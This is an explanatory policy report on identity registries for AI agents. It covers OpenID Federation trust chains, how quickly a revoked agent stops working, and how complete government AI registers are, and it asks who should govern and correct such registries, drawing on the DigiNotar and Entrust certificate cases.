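OpenID Federation gives enough detail to work through the insurer's case. Its list of participant types does not include AI agents, so this example assumes that somebody has added them. Registries A and B both belong to a federation with trust anchor T. The insurer asks B about the billing agent, and B does the following:

1. **Look for the agent.** B finds no entry of its own under the agent's identifier, which is a web address.
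2. **Fetch the agent's statement about itself.** B adds a fixed ending to that address, "/.well-known/openid-federation", as Authlete, a maker of login software, explains. The statement contains the agent's public key and names A as its registry. The agent's own key signed it, so anyone could have written it.
3. **Fetch A's statement about itself.** This contains A's public key and names T as its anchor.
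4. **Ask A about the agent.** B checks A's signature with the key from step 3, and confirms that A lists the same public key for the agent as in step 2.
5. **Ask T about A.** B checks this statement with T's public key, which it has had since it joined the federation. The statement confirms A's key, which completes the chain from T to A to the agent.
6. **Check dates and limits.** Every statement must be current, and T must have allowed A to vouch for this type of agent.

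B then gives the agent's public key to the insurer, which uses it to check the signature on the $4,100 claim. An impostor that had copied all the documents would fail this check because it would not have the secret key.

The entry also names an auditor, who has signed a trust mark stating that version 4.2.0 passed a test of its approvals. A fraudster could invent an auditor, create a pair of keys and sign a mark with a valid signature. B therefore has to confirm the auditor's key by following a second chain of statements, from the auditor up to T, and check that the auditor may issue this type of mark. A working-group discussion from 2024, *Address gaps and inconsistencies in the Trust Mark validation spec*, explains that a trust anchor publishes this information in its statement about itself.

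B can then verify the signature on the mark, confirm that the mark names this agent, and check whether the auditor has withdrawn it. If the auditor does not belong to the federation, the insurer should treat the agent as identified but unaudited. California's planned register of auditors could help if it also listed their public keys.

These checks show who vouched for the agent, but not how careful they were. Hedberg and colleagues say confidence in a participant's security or past conduct is largely outside the standard's scope.

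### How long a revoked agent keeps working

Suppose A learns at 9:00 that a thief has stolen the billing agent's key, and revokes the entry at once. B last checked the entry with A at 8:59 and stores answers for 24 hours to save time. If the thief's agent acts ten times a minute, the insurer could accept almost 14,400 actions (10 × 60 × 24) before B checks again. If B stored answers for five minutes, the insurer could accept at most 50. The average would be about half the maximum in each case, because A could revoke the entry at any point between two checks.

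King and colleagues recommend refreshing stored answers every few minutes when the stakes are high and every hour when they are lower. An hour between refreshes would allow up to 600 actions.

Delays at different stages add up. If A took an hour to publish the revocation, B's five-minute limit would still allow 650 actions. Tests for the *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* give some idea of how long it takes to pass on new entries. Across three computers, registering 30 entries and getting them all to both search services took about 18 seconds, and 2,000 took about eight minutes. The tests did not time revocations.

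There are several ways to shorten the delay:

- **Short-lived credentials.** NANDA's credentials often last less than five minutes. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that operate laboratory instruments, also relies mostly on expiry. The cost is that if A went offline for ten minutes, all its honest agents could lose their credentials. King and colleagues suggest lifetimes of hours or days, with a separate way to revoke credentials in an emergency.
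- **Immediate alerts.** A could notify B of each revocation instead of waiting to be asked. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* describes a standard for such messages, the Shared Signals Framework. B would still need regular test messages, because otherwise a broken connection would look the same as a quiet day.
- **Status lists.** A can publish the status of many agents in one file. At one bit per agent, the status of 100,000 agents takes up only 12.5 kilobytes, so B could easily fetch it every minute.

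In *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a relying party can check an agent's "passport" offline with the issuer's public key. This works even when the issuer's service is down, but it cannot show whether the passport has been revoked since it was issued.

B also needs a policy for when it cannot reach A. King and colleagues suggest rejecting the agent when the stakes are high, and otherwise accepting it, logging the decision and checking later. For payments, rejection seems clearly better, because accepting the agent would give a thief with stolen credentials a good reason to knock A offline.

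### Why the weakest registry matters most

If registry B accepts every entry from registries A, C and D, a fraudster will apply to whichever registry checks least. An insurer relying on B then gets only that registry's level of protection, however careful B is. Web certificates have the same weakness, because a browser will accept a certificate for a bank's website from any of the issuers it trusts.

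Adding members increases the risk that an impostor gets in, even if all of them are equally careful. Suppose each of ten registries has a 1% chance of admitting a particular impostor, and their mistakes are independent. An impostor who applies to all ten has a 9.6% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

One remedy is for each registry to publish how thoroughly it has checked an entry. Sharif proposes five levels, from L0 for unsigned identities to L4 for fully audited ones. B could then accept only entries at L3 or above. This works only if every registry defines L3 the same way.

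Registries can easily misread each other's levels because existing scales add checks in different orders. Zhang and colleagues' scale and the Agent Name Service (ANS) scale both have three levels, but the first adds the transparency log before the signed domain records, and ANS adds it after them. An agent with a log entry but no signed domain records would reach the second level on Zhang and colleagues' scale but only the lowest in ANS. Neither scale measures how carefully the registry investigated the company behind the agent.

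*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* compares registries that differ in similar ways. The registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to tools, requires a GitHub account and, for some names, proof of control over a web domain. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID relies on a company's own Microsoft directory. The trustworthiness of an A2A Agent Card depends almost entirely on the security of the website that hosts it. B would therefore do better to look at which facts a registry checked than to compare labels.

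B can also check the entries it receives from other registries. In *LAP*, a registry compares the safety class that a laboratory claims for an instrument with a minimum that the community has set for that type. A registry of agents could similarly refuse to list as "low risk" any agent that files insurance claims. B could repeat A's checks on a random sample of entries. If 5% of A's entries were false and B's checks could detect them, a sample of 60 would reveal at least one about 95% of the time.

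As a last resort, a federation can suspend a registry. This protects relying parties quickly, but it also cuts off the registry's honest agents. In a snapshot of the OpenAgenet pilot, one registrar held 18,938 of the 22,088 entries, so suspending it would have removed 86% of the network. A federation that depended so heavily on one member might hesitate to suspend it. A less drastic option is to limit what each registry may vouch for. If B accepted A's entries only for billing agents, a mistake by A could not cause B to accept a false surgical robot.

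### When entries conflict

Names that end with a registry's name prevent two agents from sharing a name, but one agent can still have several. If the billing agent registers with both A and C, and A revokes its entry, the agent can present its entry from C instead. B has to compare the public keys or original web domains for the two entries to notice this, and a thorough fraudster would change both.

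B could reject any agent that even one registry has revoked. This would stop the billing agent from switching to C, but it would also let a careless or hostile registry shut out a competitor's agents. A reasonable compromise would be to let only the issuing registry revoke an entry, while a warning from another registry would trigger a temporary hold and a check by a person. King and colleagues want status replies to distinguish suspension from revocation, which would make such a hold practical.

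Conflicts over permissions are easier to resolve. When several policies apply to an agent, Zou and colleagues allow only what all of them permit. If A's entry let the billing agent file claims of up to $10,000 and C's only up to $5,000, the insurer would apply the $5,000 limit. In OpenID Federation, though, an organisation in two federations can have two valid chains with different policies. The relying party chooses which chain to use, so two insurers could apply different limits to the same agent.

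The AGNTCY directory identifies each record by its hash. Comparing hashes shows whether two registries hold the same record, but not which of two different records is right.

### What is in use

The 2025 paper *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* called interoperability "the Critical Gap". Developers of NANDA and AGNTCY helped write it, so they had an interest in the solutions it recommended, but most registry designs still do not connect to each other.

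| Design | Status | Links between organisations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenID Federation | Final standard | In use for people's logins, including Italy's national digital identity |
| Agent Name Service | Draft specifications with working software | The AGNTCY directory can verify its identities |
| ARD | Proposal | ANS Finder, a search tool, passes its registry tests |
| OpenAgenet | Public pilot | Two registrars and two search services under one root |
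| NANDA | Initial deployment at MIT announced in 2025 | Hosting at 15 universities and a link to AGNTCY were planned |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prototype | Tested with agents on an Alibaba Cloud platform |
| InterSAGE | Design paper | None reported |

OpenID Federation has the strongest track record. The OpenID Foundation reports that implementers from nine countries tested nine versions of the software together in Amsterdam in February 2026. But *OpenID Federation in the wild* describes production uses for people and institutions, not AI agents.

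The links to ANS and ARD are the main advance for agents since the 2025 comparison. The Linux Foundation announced them in November 2026, when it took on ANS as a project with the support of 11 organisations. They let one system search for or check an identity from another. The announcement does not say that either system passes on revocations or accepts the other's audits.

Many services have no verified identity to share. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic way to verify identity. Only 4,724 of the OpenAgenet pilot's 22,088 entries are agent services, while 16,410 are MCP servers.

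## How complete are the government registers of AI?

Several governments keep registers of AI systems, but the few reviews of them have found large gaps. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or were trying out. They named 433, and only about 5% of those were in the country's public algorithm register. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' lists of AI uses (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

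A register can fail because organisations never enter some of their systems, enter wrong or incomplete facts, or let correct entries go out of date. The evidence is much better for the first two failures than for the third.

Most of these registers list types of AI systems or uses of AI, not individual running agents, although Estonia plans to give agents their own IDs. One entry could cover billing software that runs in fifty hospitals, so the insurer could not use that entry to identify the agent that filed the $4,100 claim. But the registers show how fully organisations report when a government asks them to.

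| Register | Who enters what | Who checks the entries | Size or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Providers enter systems meant for sensitive uses; public bodies enter their use of them | Providers must prove their identity; the Act names nobody to check the rest | Full launch planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China's filings | Companies enter public-facing algorithms and generative AI services that could influence public opinion | The internet regulator reviews each filing | 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 |
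| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments and many associated bodies enter tools that affect the public | Each body writes its own record, which the government publishes centrally | 125 records in April 2026 |
| Dutch algorithm register | Public bodies enter algorithms, with no general legal duty in 2024 | Each body writes its own entries | About 5% of 433 reported AI systems in 2024 |
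| US federal inventories | Civilian agencies enter their uses of AI | Agencies report on themselves; GAO has reviewed some inventories | 3,611 uses in 2025 |

### The EU database

According to Springlex's *Article 49 Registration*, the EU AI Act requires a provider to register itself and any system meant for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III before selling the system or putting it into service. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, but private companies need not. Systems that control critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supplies, go into national registers instead.

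The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what a provider has to enter and keep up to date, including the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and whether it is still on the market. The list has no separate field for a version number or a hash, so a provider could replace the underlying model without visibly changing the entry. A public authority's entry links to the provider's and summarises the authority's assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

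Providers enter this information themselves. The European Commission's *Article 71* makes the Commission responsible for running the database but names nobody to check the entries. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, providers must prove their identity when they sign up, with documents that vary by country. For biometric systems, they also supply a copy of the certificate from the outside body that assessed the system. For most other systems, the provider's identity may be the only fact anyone has verified at registration.

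The public will not see entries for law enforcement, migration and border control, which go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Under *Article 49*, these entries are also shorter, omitting the certificate and the description of the system's inputs and logic.

Providers must register a system whose use is on the high-risk list even if they conclude that the system itself is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that civil society groups and some legislators criticised the idea as a possible loophole. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 kept the duty but deleted the fields for the provider's summary of its reasons and the countries where it sells the system. Readers will see which legal condition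 the provider relies on but not why the provider thinks its system meets it. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems is not yet fully operational. In August 2026, the European Commission presented its *High-Risk AI Systems Database* as the official database, but it still had the label "POC", presumably for "proof of concept". Henning (2026) reported in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission would not establish the database until the second half of 2027.

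Henning also noticed that the amending regulation had not postponed the article on registration, so companies might have had to register by 2 August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. It would be hard to penalise a company for not registering a system when the law does not yet classify it as high-risk and the database is not ready.

Even a perfectly kept EU database would omit most AI systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate, made while the Commission was preparing the Act, that 85% of systems would face no requirements. The exemption for older systems also covers registration, so many companies that launch before December 2027 may never have to register. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, a member of the European Parliament warns that this timetable rewards companies for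 launching their riskier systems early.

### Systems that never appear

To find missing entries, a reviewer has to start from a source outside the register, just as an auditor checks the billing agent's log against the insurer's list of claims. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this by asking organisations which AI systems they used. The 5% registration rate it found does not measure lawbreaking, because registration was not compulsory and many of the 433 systems were experiments. If the organisations forgot or concealed some unregistered systems, the true rate was even lower.

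An executive order of 2020 and a later statute require US agencies to publish their uses of AI every year, but the Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials could not establish why it had published none before, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. The agency had a list in 2024 but kept it internal, according to ExecutiveGov. A senator asked that year why the agency had not reported certain uses, when it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in its loan programmes.

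NASA's inventory grew from 18 uses of AI in 2024 to 425 in 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI but had started to include research and development in the inventory, partly because of new reporting requirements. If most of the 425 uses already existed in 2024, that year's inventory listed only about one in twenty of them. Not all the omissions broke the rules, which exempt most basic and applied research.

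This also makes the national totals hard to interpret. FedScoop gives 2,133 uses for 2024, and ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 3,611 for 2025. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. The Department of Energy's count rose in 2023, fell in 2024 and more than quadrupled to 340 in 2025. The department attributed the 2023 rise to a clarification of what counted as research.

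Some omissions are official policy. The inventories exclude the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The Justice Department calls its 2025 inventory incomplete because it withheld some information under legal restrictions, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The White House's Office of Management and Budget, which runs the inventories, also lets agencies report some common commercial products in consolidated form under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). A single entry could therefore represent a chatbot that thousands of employees use for very different tasks.

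In the UK, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. Each record explains how and why a public body uses a tool. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, records for all the relevant tools that departments had identified as of March that year. The register could still be incomplete, because the target left out the departments' associated public bodies and relied on departments to identify their own tools, some of which they may have overlooked.

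Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each. That seems low for organisations of this size, but only an outside search for unlisted tools could show how many records are missing.

### Entries that are wrong

The most systematic check of accuracy is GAO's 2023 review of inventories for the 2022 fiscal year. GAO compared entries from 23 large civilian agencies with the government's instructions. Three agencies reported no uses of AI. The other 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five agencies gave complete information for every use. Some of the other 15 left out required details, such as whether a system was in operation or still being planned. Two agencies listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

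The figure of 15 out of 20 counts agencies with at least one problem, so it does not mean that 75% of entries were wrong. One agency might have had a single blank field and another hundreds. GAO's comparison was also better suited to finding blank fields than false descriptions, so a well-written but inaccurate entry could easily have passed.

GAO recommended corrections to all 15 agencies. The Department of Homeland Security responded with its 2023 inventory, but GAO found it still had gaps. Reporting has since improved, according to FedScoop, although agencies left the category blank for a significant share of the uses they reported in 2025.

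Classification errors may be more serious than blank fields. US agencies have to label a use "high-impact" if AI is a principal basis for certain important decisions or actions. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 such uses in the 2025 inventory, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies listed another 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but that they had decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who studied the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She considered that definition "extremely narrow".

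In April 2026, agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to AI uses labeled high-impact or stop using them. FedScoop found that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, and that some removed the label from certain uses. An outsider cannot tell from the inventory whether those agencies were correcting mistakes or avoiding the safeguards. The EU database will have a similar weakness, because a provider that classifies its own system as not high-risk avoids most of the AI Act's requirements.

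### Entries that go out of date

An annual inventory can be almost a year out of date even if every entry was correct when the agency wrote it. The US government moved the publication deadline for the 2025 inventory from 2 December to 28 January because of a shutdown. An agency that adopted a new system in February 2026 might not list it publicly until the following winter.

Agencies marked about 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory as retired. But some agencies do not maintain the permanent ID that the rules require for each use. Without an ID, a reader who cannot find last year's "claims assistant" in this year's list cannot tell whether the agency shut it down or renamed it.

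Information can also disappear while a system stays in use. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its risk management in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. She said the department might still be taking the same precautions, but the missing detail made her less confident that it was.

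The EU and China both require companies to update their entries, and China sets a deadline of ten working days after a change to a filed algorithm. If companies comply, these rules should keep entries more current than an annual inventory would. A registrar could check compliance by asking the companies behind a random sample of entries to show the system now in use. None of the reviews described here has measured the share of outdated entries in this way.

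### Do checks and penalties improve coverage?

China comes closest to making registration a condition of doing business. Since March 2022, companies have had to file details, including a self-assessment, within ten working days of launching any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They must display the filing number on their website or app, so that users can see if it is missing, and can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for breaking the rules. Since August 2023, generative AI services that could have the same effects have also needed a security assessment, and in practice the regulator reviews them before they open to the public.

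These rules give companies a strong reason to register, and probably no major public chatbot operates openly in China without a filing. But the regulator's count of 302 services at the end of 2024 does not show how many smaller ones were missing, and the generative AI rules do not cover systems that companies use only internally. China's register may well be more complete than the Dutch one, but nobody appears to have tested both in the same way.

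UK public bodies had published few records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard by November 2024, when a government spokesperson said the standard was "now mandatory for all departments", according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent". By May 2025, the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 36 new records within a few months. The total reached 125 by April 2026.

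The requirement probably helped, but the government also faced press criticism, set a public deadline and had a central team working on the records. Departments were probably also adopting more AI during the same period. No one can tell from the increase how much each factor contributed.

A legal duty to publish an inventory is not enough by itself, since the Small Business Administration went years without a public one. The agency published its inventory two months before GAO released its critical report, which suggests that outside scrutiny had some effect, although the timing could be a coincidence. Penalties also do little if nobody looks hard for breaches, as New York City's enforcement of its bias-audit law suggests.

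The EU database will give companies two of the stronger incentives to register, since they must do so before selling a system and member states must set penalties for breaking the Act. It may therefore list most products from well-known companies. Checking will be weaker, so it may also contain many entries that nobody has compared with the systems they describe.

The UK could provide better evidence on cause and effect. In *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister describes the standard's introduction as a "phased mandatory rollout". Researchers could compare bodies that had to publish early with similar bodies that had to publish later, using contracts and spending records to find unlisted tools in both groups. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes the government's own March 2026 evaluation, which examined whether the records improve public understanding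 and trust, a separate question from whether they are complete or true.

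## Who should run a registry, and who can correct it?

If a registry mistakenly suspends the billing agent on a Friday evening and the insurers that rely on the registry stop paying the hospital's claims, the billing firm needs someone who can restore the entry quickly. If the registry lists impostors and ignores complaints, the insurers need someone who can overrule or replace the registry. Most proposals for registries of AI agents describe registration in detail but leave both kinds of correction to future work.

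### Six candidates

| Candidate | Who sets the rules | Who pays | Who can remove an entry | Where an operator can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state, as in Estonia's plan | Parliament and ministries | Undecided | Undecided | Probably the administrative courts |
| An industry foundation, as with Agent Name Service (ANS) | A steering committee, for the specification | Undecided | The registration authority that created the entry | No procedure yet |
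| A body modelled on domain-name governance, as Innovation Labs intends | The company, with an advisory council | Presumably its parent company, for now | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |
| A supervised federation, as with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) | A foundation overseen by financial regulators | The registered organisations | The issuer, which changes the entry's status but keeps it public | The issuer, then the foundation |
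| A cloud vendor | The vendor | Its customers | The vendor | The vendor, then the courts |
| A blockchain with no operator | The authors of the code | Whoever registers | Only the holder of the entry's key | Nowhere |

A state can back a registry with courts and legal penalties. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* describes a proposal from eesti.ai, a national AI programme backed by Estonia's Government Office. Agents with considerable decision-making power would get a digital ID. It would record their riskier permissions, such as making payments, publishing documents or editing code, and help investigators trace what they did. It would not give agents the rights of a person. The magazine calls this the first concrete government proposal of its kind, but the plan is incomplete.

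Estonia has shown that it can correct a register on a large scale. In November 2017, after researchers found a flaw in the chips of its identity cards, the government suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards until holders updated them. But an American insurer would have to decide whether to rely on Estonia's checks, and might not want to rely on those of a less friendly government.

### Agent Name Service

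An industry foundation can offer a standard that competitors are willing to share. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) argues that without such a standard, each company's agents will work best with its preferred merchants and payment providers. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells the domain names that every ANS identity needs. The concern is still reasonable, since a cloud vendor that ran the main registry could disadvantage agents hosted elsewhere.

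The Linux Foundation took in the Agent Name Service (ANS) on 10 November 2026. A five-person steering committee now oversees the project, and three of its members work for GoDaddy (Rudra, 2026, *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*). The committee must hold an election within 12 months. After that, no company may have half or more of the seats, which would limit GoDaddy to two of five. Two companies with two seats each could still outvote the fifth member.

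The committee controls the specification, but a company that registers agents decides what happens to a particular entry. GoDaddy already runs a registration service that developers can test. The April 2026 draft of *ANS v2* by Courtney and colleagues, which has since expired, describes how such a company would remove an entry:

- **At the operator's request:** the operator signs a request to revoke its own agent.
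- **After a change of control:** if a different operator registers an agent at the same domain, the registration authority must revoke the earlier registration.
- **After a failed check:** if the operator repeatedly fails to prove control of the domain, the authority revokes its registrations.
- **After outside reports:** if several monitors report a mismatch and the authority confirms it, the authority tells search services to hide the agent. It can reverse this step, whereas revocation is permanent.

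Under the rule on changes of control, a thief who hijacked the billing firm's domain and registered an agent there could cause the authority to revoke the genuine agent. The draft leaves dispute arbitration, fees and control of the root certificates to a future paper.

Existing bodies govern only part of ANS. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, sets the rules for an agent's domain name. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate companies agree on rules, covers the certificate for the agent's web address. The certificate that names the agent's version has to come from a private issuer, because the forum's rules prevent public issuers from issuing it. In a slide presentation, GoDaddy (2026) describes ANS as "subject to existing governance" by ICANN, the forum and the IETF, but the IETF has not adopted or endorsed the ANS drafts.

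An operator that loses its domain also loses its ANS identity. The companies that sell and manage domains are therefore gatekeepers of a sort, although one supporter quoted by the Linux Foundation (2026) promises a system with "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper."

### Copying domain-name governance

Innovation Labs is developing DNSid, which would link each agent to its owner through a domain name. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, joined its advisory council in July 2026. Constantin notes that Innovation Labs is a division of Identity Digital, which runs domain registries, so it too could profit if agents need domains.

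Other members of the council include a former chief technology officer of ICANN and a former director of signals intelligence at the US National Security Agency. The council's mandate is to guide the company, according to Enterprise AI World's *Innovation Labs by Identity Digital Announce Initiative to Help Shape Accountability Framework*. Advisers can't normally overrule the company they advise. This could become a problem because DNSid's record of ownership is supposed to survive any change to the agent, so a mistake in the record would also survive unless someone had the power to correct it.

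Domain-name governance is a useful model because it divides power. ICANN contracts with the companies that run registries, registrars sell names to the public, and separate panels decide many trademark disputes. If a registry for one of the newer domain endings fails, ICANN can bring in an emergency operator.

Drake copies much of this structure. A governance authority would accredit one registry operator and many competing registrars. The operator would regularly deposit encrypted copies of its records so that a successor could take over without changing any agent's identifier. But Drake's organisation currently runs the test registrar and has built drafts of the registry and the governance portal, so these roles are separate only in the design.

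A group called Agent Community has applied to ICANN for a new domain ending, .agent. It has proposed governance commitments that ICANN could enforce by contract, even if a different company later ran the registry. This would give outsiders more protection than an advisory council does. But ICANN has not yet approved the application, and Agent Community's *Governance* shows that the group is still working out its rules on voting and its board.

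### Regulators, vendors and blockchains

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system already combines a worldwide register with public oversight. Regulators promoted it after the 2008 financial crisis, during which they had struggled to work out which companies owed money to which. GLEIF, a Swiss non-profit, accredits the organisations that issue LEIs and can withdraw their accreditation. A committee of more than 65 public authorities oversees GLEIF.

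Registered organisations pay the issuers, which pay GLEIF. If an organisation stops renewing its LEI, its entry stays public with the status "lapsed". Anyone can challenge an entry through GLEIF, and the issuer must then investigate. An organisation can switch issuers and keep its LEI.

The LEI identifies the billing firm but not its agent, and the committee's members are experts in finance rather than software. The committee would probably need a new mandate and new staff to decide whether someone had wrongly suspended an agent. A more modest use of the LEI is to identify the operator in another registry's entries, which ANS already allows.

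Of the candidates, only a cloud vendor can stop the agent itself. It also knows which customer is paying for the agent. But the vendor sets the rules, enforces them and hears the complaints, and it may compete with the operator it removes.

If a registry runs on a blockchain, no company can remove an honest operator's entry. But if a thief transfers an entry, nobody can restore it unless most of the blockchain's community agrees to change its history, which they are unlikely to do for one billing agent. Most of the Ethereum community did agree to this in 2016, to reverse a theft of about 3.6 million ether. Some users refused, and their version continues as Ethereum Classic.

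### DigiNotar

The closest precedent is the system of certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Certificate authorities issue them, and browsers have lists of the authorities they trust.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also served the Dutch government. From 10 July the intruder created at least 531 false certificates, including one that could be used to impersonate any Google site. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it found, but missed the Google one and did not tell the public.

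In late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities that Google's sites used, and DigiNotar was not on it. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the false certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran. Whoever used the certificate could probably have read those people's email.

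Browser makers couldn't block just the false certificates because nobody had a complete list. DigiNotar's logs were mostly on servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so the absence of a suspicious entry didn't prove that nothing had happened. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, which also affected its honest customers.

Mozilla at first made an exception for certificates that DigiNotar had issued under the Dutch government's programme, because the government had assessed them as safe. The government withdrew that assessment within days, and Mozilla ended the exception. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give public bodies time to replace their certificates. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September, about three weeks after the public learned of the attack.

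### Later removals

The DigiNotar attack encouraged the development of Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs described earlier. Browser makers have since removed several other authorities:

| Authority | Year of decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| CNNIC (China) | 2015 | A company it had authorised created false certificates for Google sites |
| WoSign and StartCom | 2016 | WoSign backdated certificates to avoid a ban on a weak hash function, and concealed its purchase of StartCom |
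| Symantec | 2017 | Years of poor checking; Google said at least 30,000 certificates were affected, while Symantec admitted to 127 |
| TrustCor | 2022 | Ties to a company linked to spyware, without evidence of false certificates |
| Entrust | 2024 | Repeated breaches of the rules and slow corrections |

Entrust's removal is the most useful comparison because nobody showed that an attacker had misused its certificates. In March 2024 more than 26,000 of them turned out to lack a required link to Entrust's policies. The rules gave Entrust five days to revoke them, but it initially declined, arguing that the error was harmless and revocation would disrupt its customers.

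Mozilla published a list of Entrust's recent failures in May, and Entrust responded with a plan to improve. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates in the autumn, citing six years of compliance failures and broken commitments. Mozilla and Apple set similar dates. Certificates issued before the cut-off continued to work until they expired, so websites had time to change supplier. In January 2025 Entrust agreed to sell its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

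An authority that will not meet a deadline when the error is harmless may also miss it when the error is dangerous, and browser makers have to act before an attack happens. Entrust's customers might still reasonably have thought the response harsh for a missing link.

### What made correction possible

Public logs let outsiders find bad certificates without the cooperation of the authority that issued them. In 2015, Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that Symantec had issued without permission. The rules also required authorities to report their failures in public, so Google could cite six years of Entrust's own incident reports.

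A few browser makers could act on this evidence. Few websites will buy a certificate that Chrome rejects, so Google could stop trusting Entrust's certificates without a court order or Entrust's consent. The threat of removal was credible because browser makers had removed other authorities before and customers could switch to another one. Large authorities were harder to remove. In 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates, and Chrome did not finish removing its trust in Symantec until October 2018.

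Certificate authorities have no independent body to appeal to. Entrust could defend itself in a public forum, but each browser maker made the final decision about whether its own product would keep trusting Entrust. Google also has its own certificate authority, so it helps decide which of its competitors can stay in business.

A 2024 EU law partly changes this for certificate authorities that European governments have approved. Browsers must generally recognise their certificates. A browser maker with good reason to suspect a security breach can take precautions, but it must notify regulators, and a national supervisor investigates. If the supervisor lets the certificate authority keep its approved status, it asks the browser maker to lift the precautions. Hundreds of researchers had warned that an earlier version of the law could let governments intercept web traffic. Outside review protects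 a certificate authority from being removed unfairly, but it can also keep a dangerous certificate authority in place.

### What AI agents lack

Registries of AI agents have few of these conditions:

- **Common logs:** ANS uses public logs, but many registries don't. The hospital has no single place to look for every agent registered in its name.
- **Powerful relying parties:** no software stands between agents and online services in the way that browsers stand between people and websites. Payment networks, cloud vendors or a group of large insurers could take on this role.
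- **A credible threat:** most services still accept agents that no registry has verified, so a registry's customers would lose little if someone removed it.
- **Deadlines:** registries have no shared rule like the five-day limit that Entrust missed.
- **An easy exit:** operators need to be able to move to another registry before anyone can remove a bad one without harming them. Drake's design provides for this, but most registries would make the operator start again.

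Pressure from relying parties would probably improve registries fastest. If the five insurers that paid most of a hospital's bills accepted only registries with public logs and published incident reports, the billing firm would have a strong reason to choose such a registry.

### Who audits the registry?

Certificate authorities usually choose and pay their own auditors. DigiNotar had passed an audit before it was attacked. Browser makers had in effect begun supervising the auditors by 2016, when Mozilla stopped accepting audits from the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, which had audited WoSign.

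Courtney and colleagues rely more on continuous monitoring. In their draft, independent monitors check an agent's live records and publish signed reports with evidence. The registration authority may not act on only one monitor's report, and it must check each finding itself. This protects the billing agent from a competitor's false report. But if the authority is mistaken or dishonest, it would be checking complaints about its own work.

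The same company may run both the registration authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that it could then forge events with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root hash on a distributed ledger, which would make old entries hard to rewrite but would not show that a new entry was genuine.

An auditor would cover more of these risks if the relying parties appointed it and it had access to the evidence behind a random sample of entries. Relying parties and registries could both pay into a fund for the audits, so that no registry paid its auditor directly.

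### May a government order a worldwide delisting?

Governments can already seize domain names through the companies that run the registries. In 2012 US authorities seized the gambling site bodog.com, although its owner had registered it through a Canadian company. They served the order on Verisign, the Virginia company that runs the .com registry. But in 2022 ICANN refused Ukraine's request to revoke Russia's .ru domain, saying it had to remain neutral.

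Courts disagree about whether search engines must remove results worldwide. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google hide a company's websites from searches worldwide, and a US court then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that EU privacy law does not require worldwide removal, but did not rule it out.

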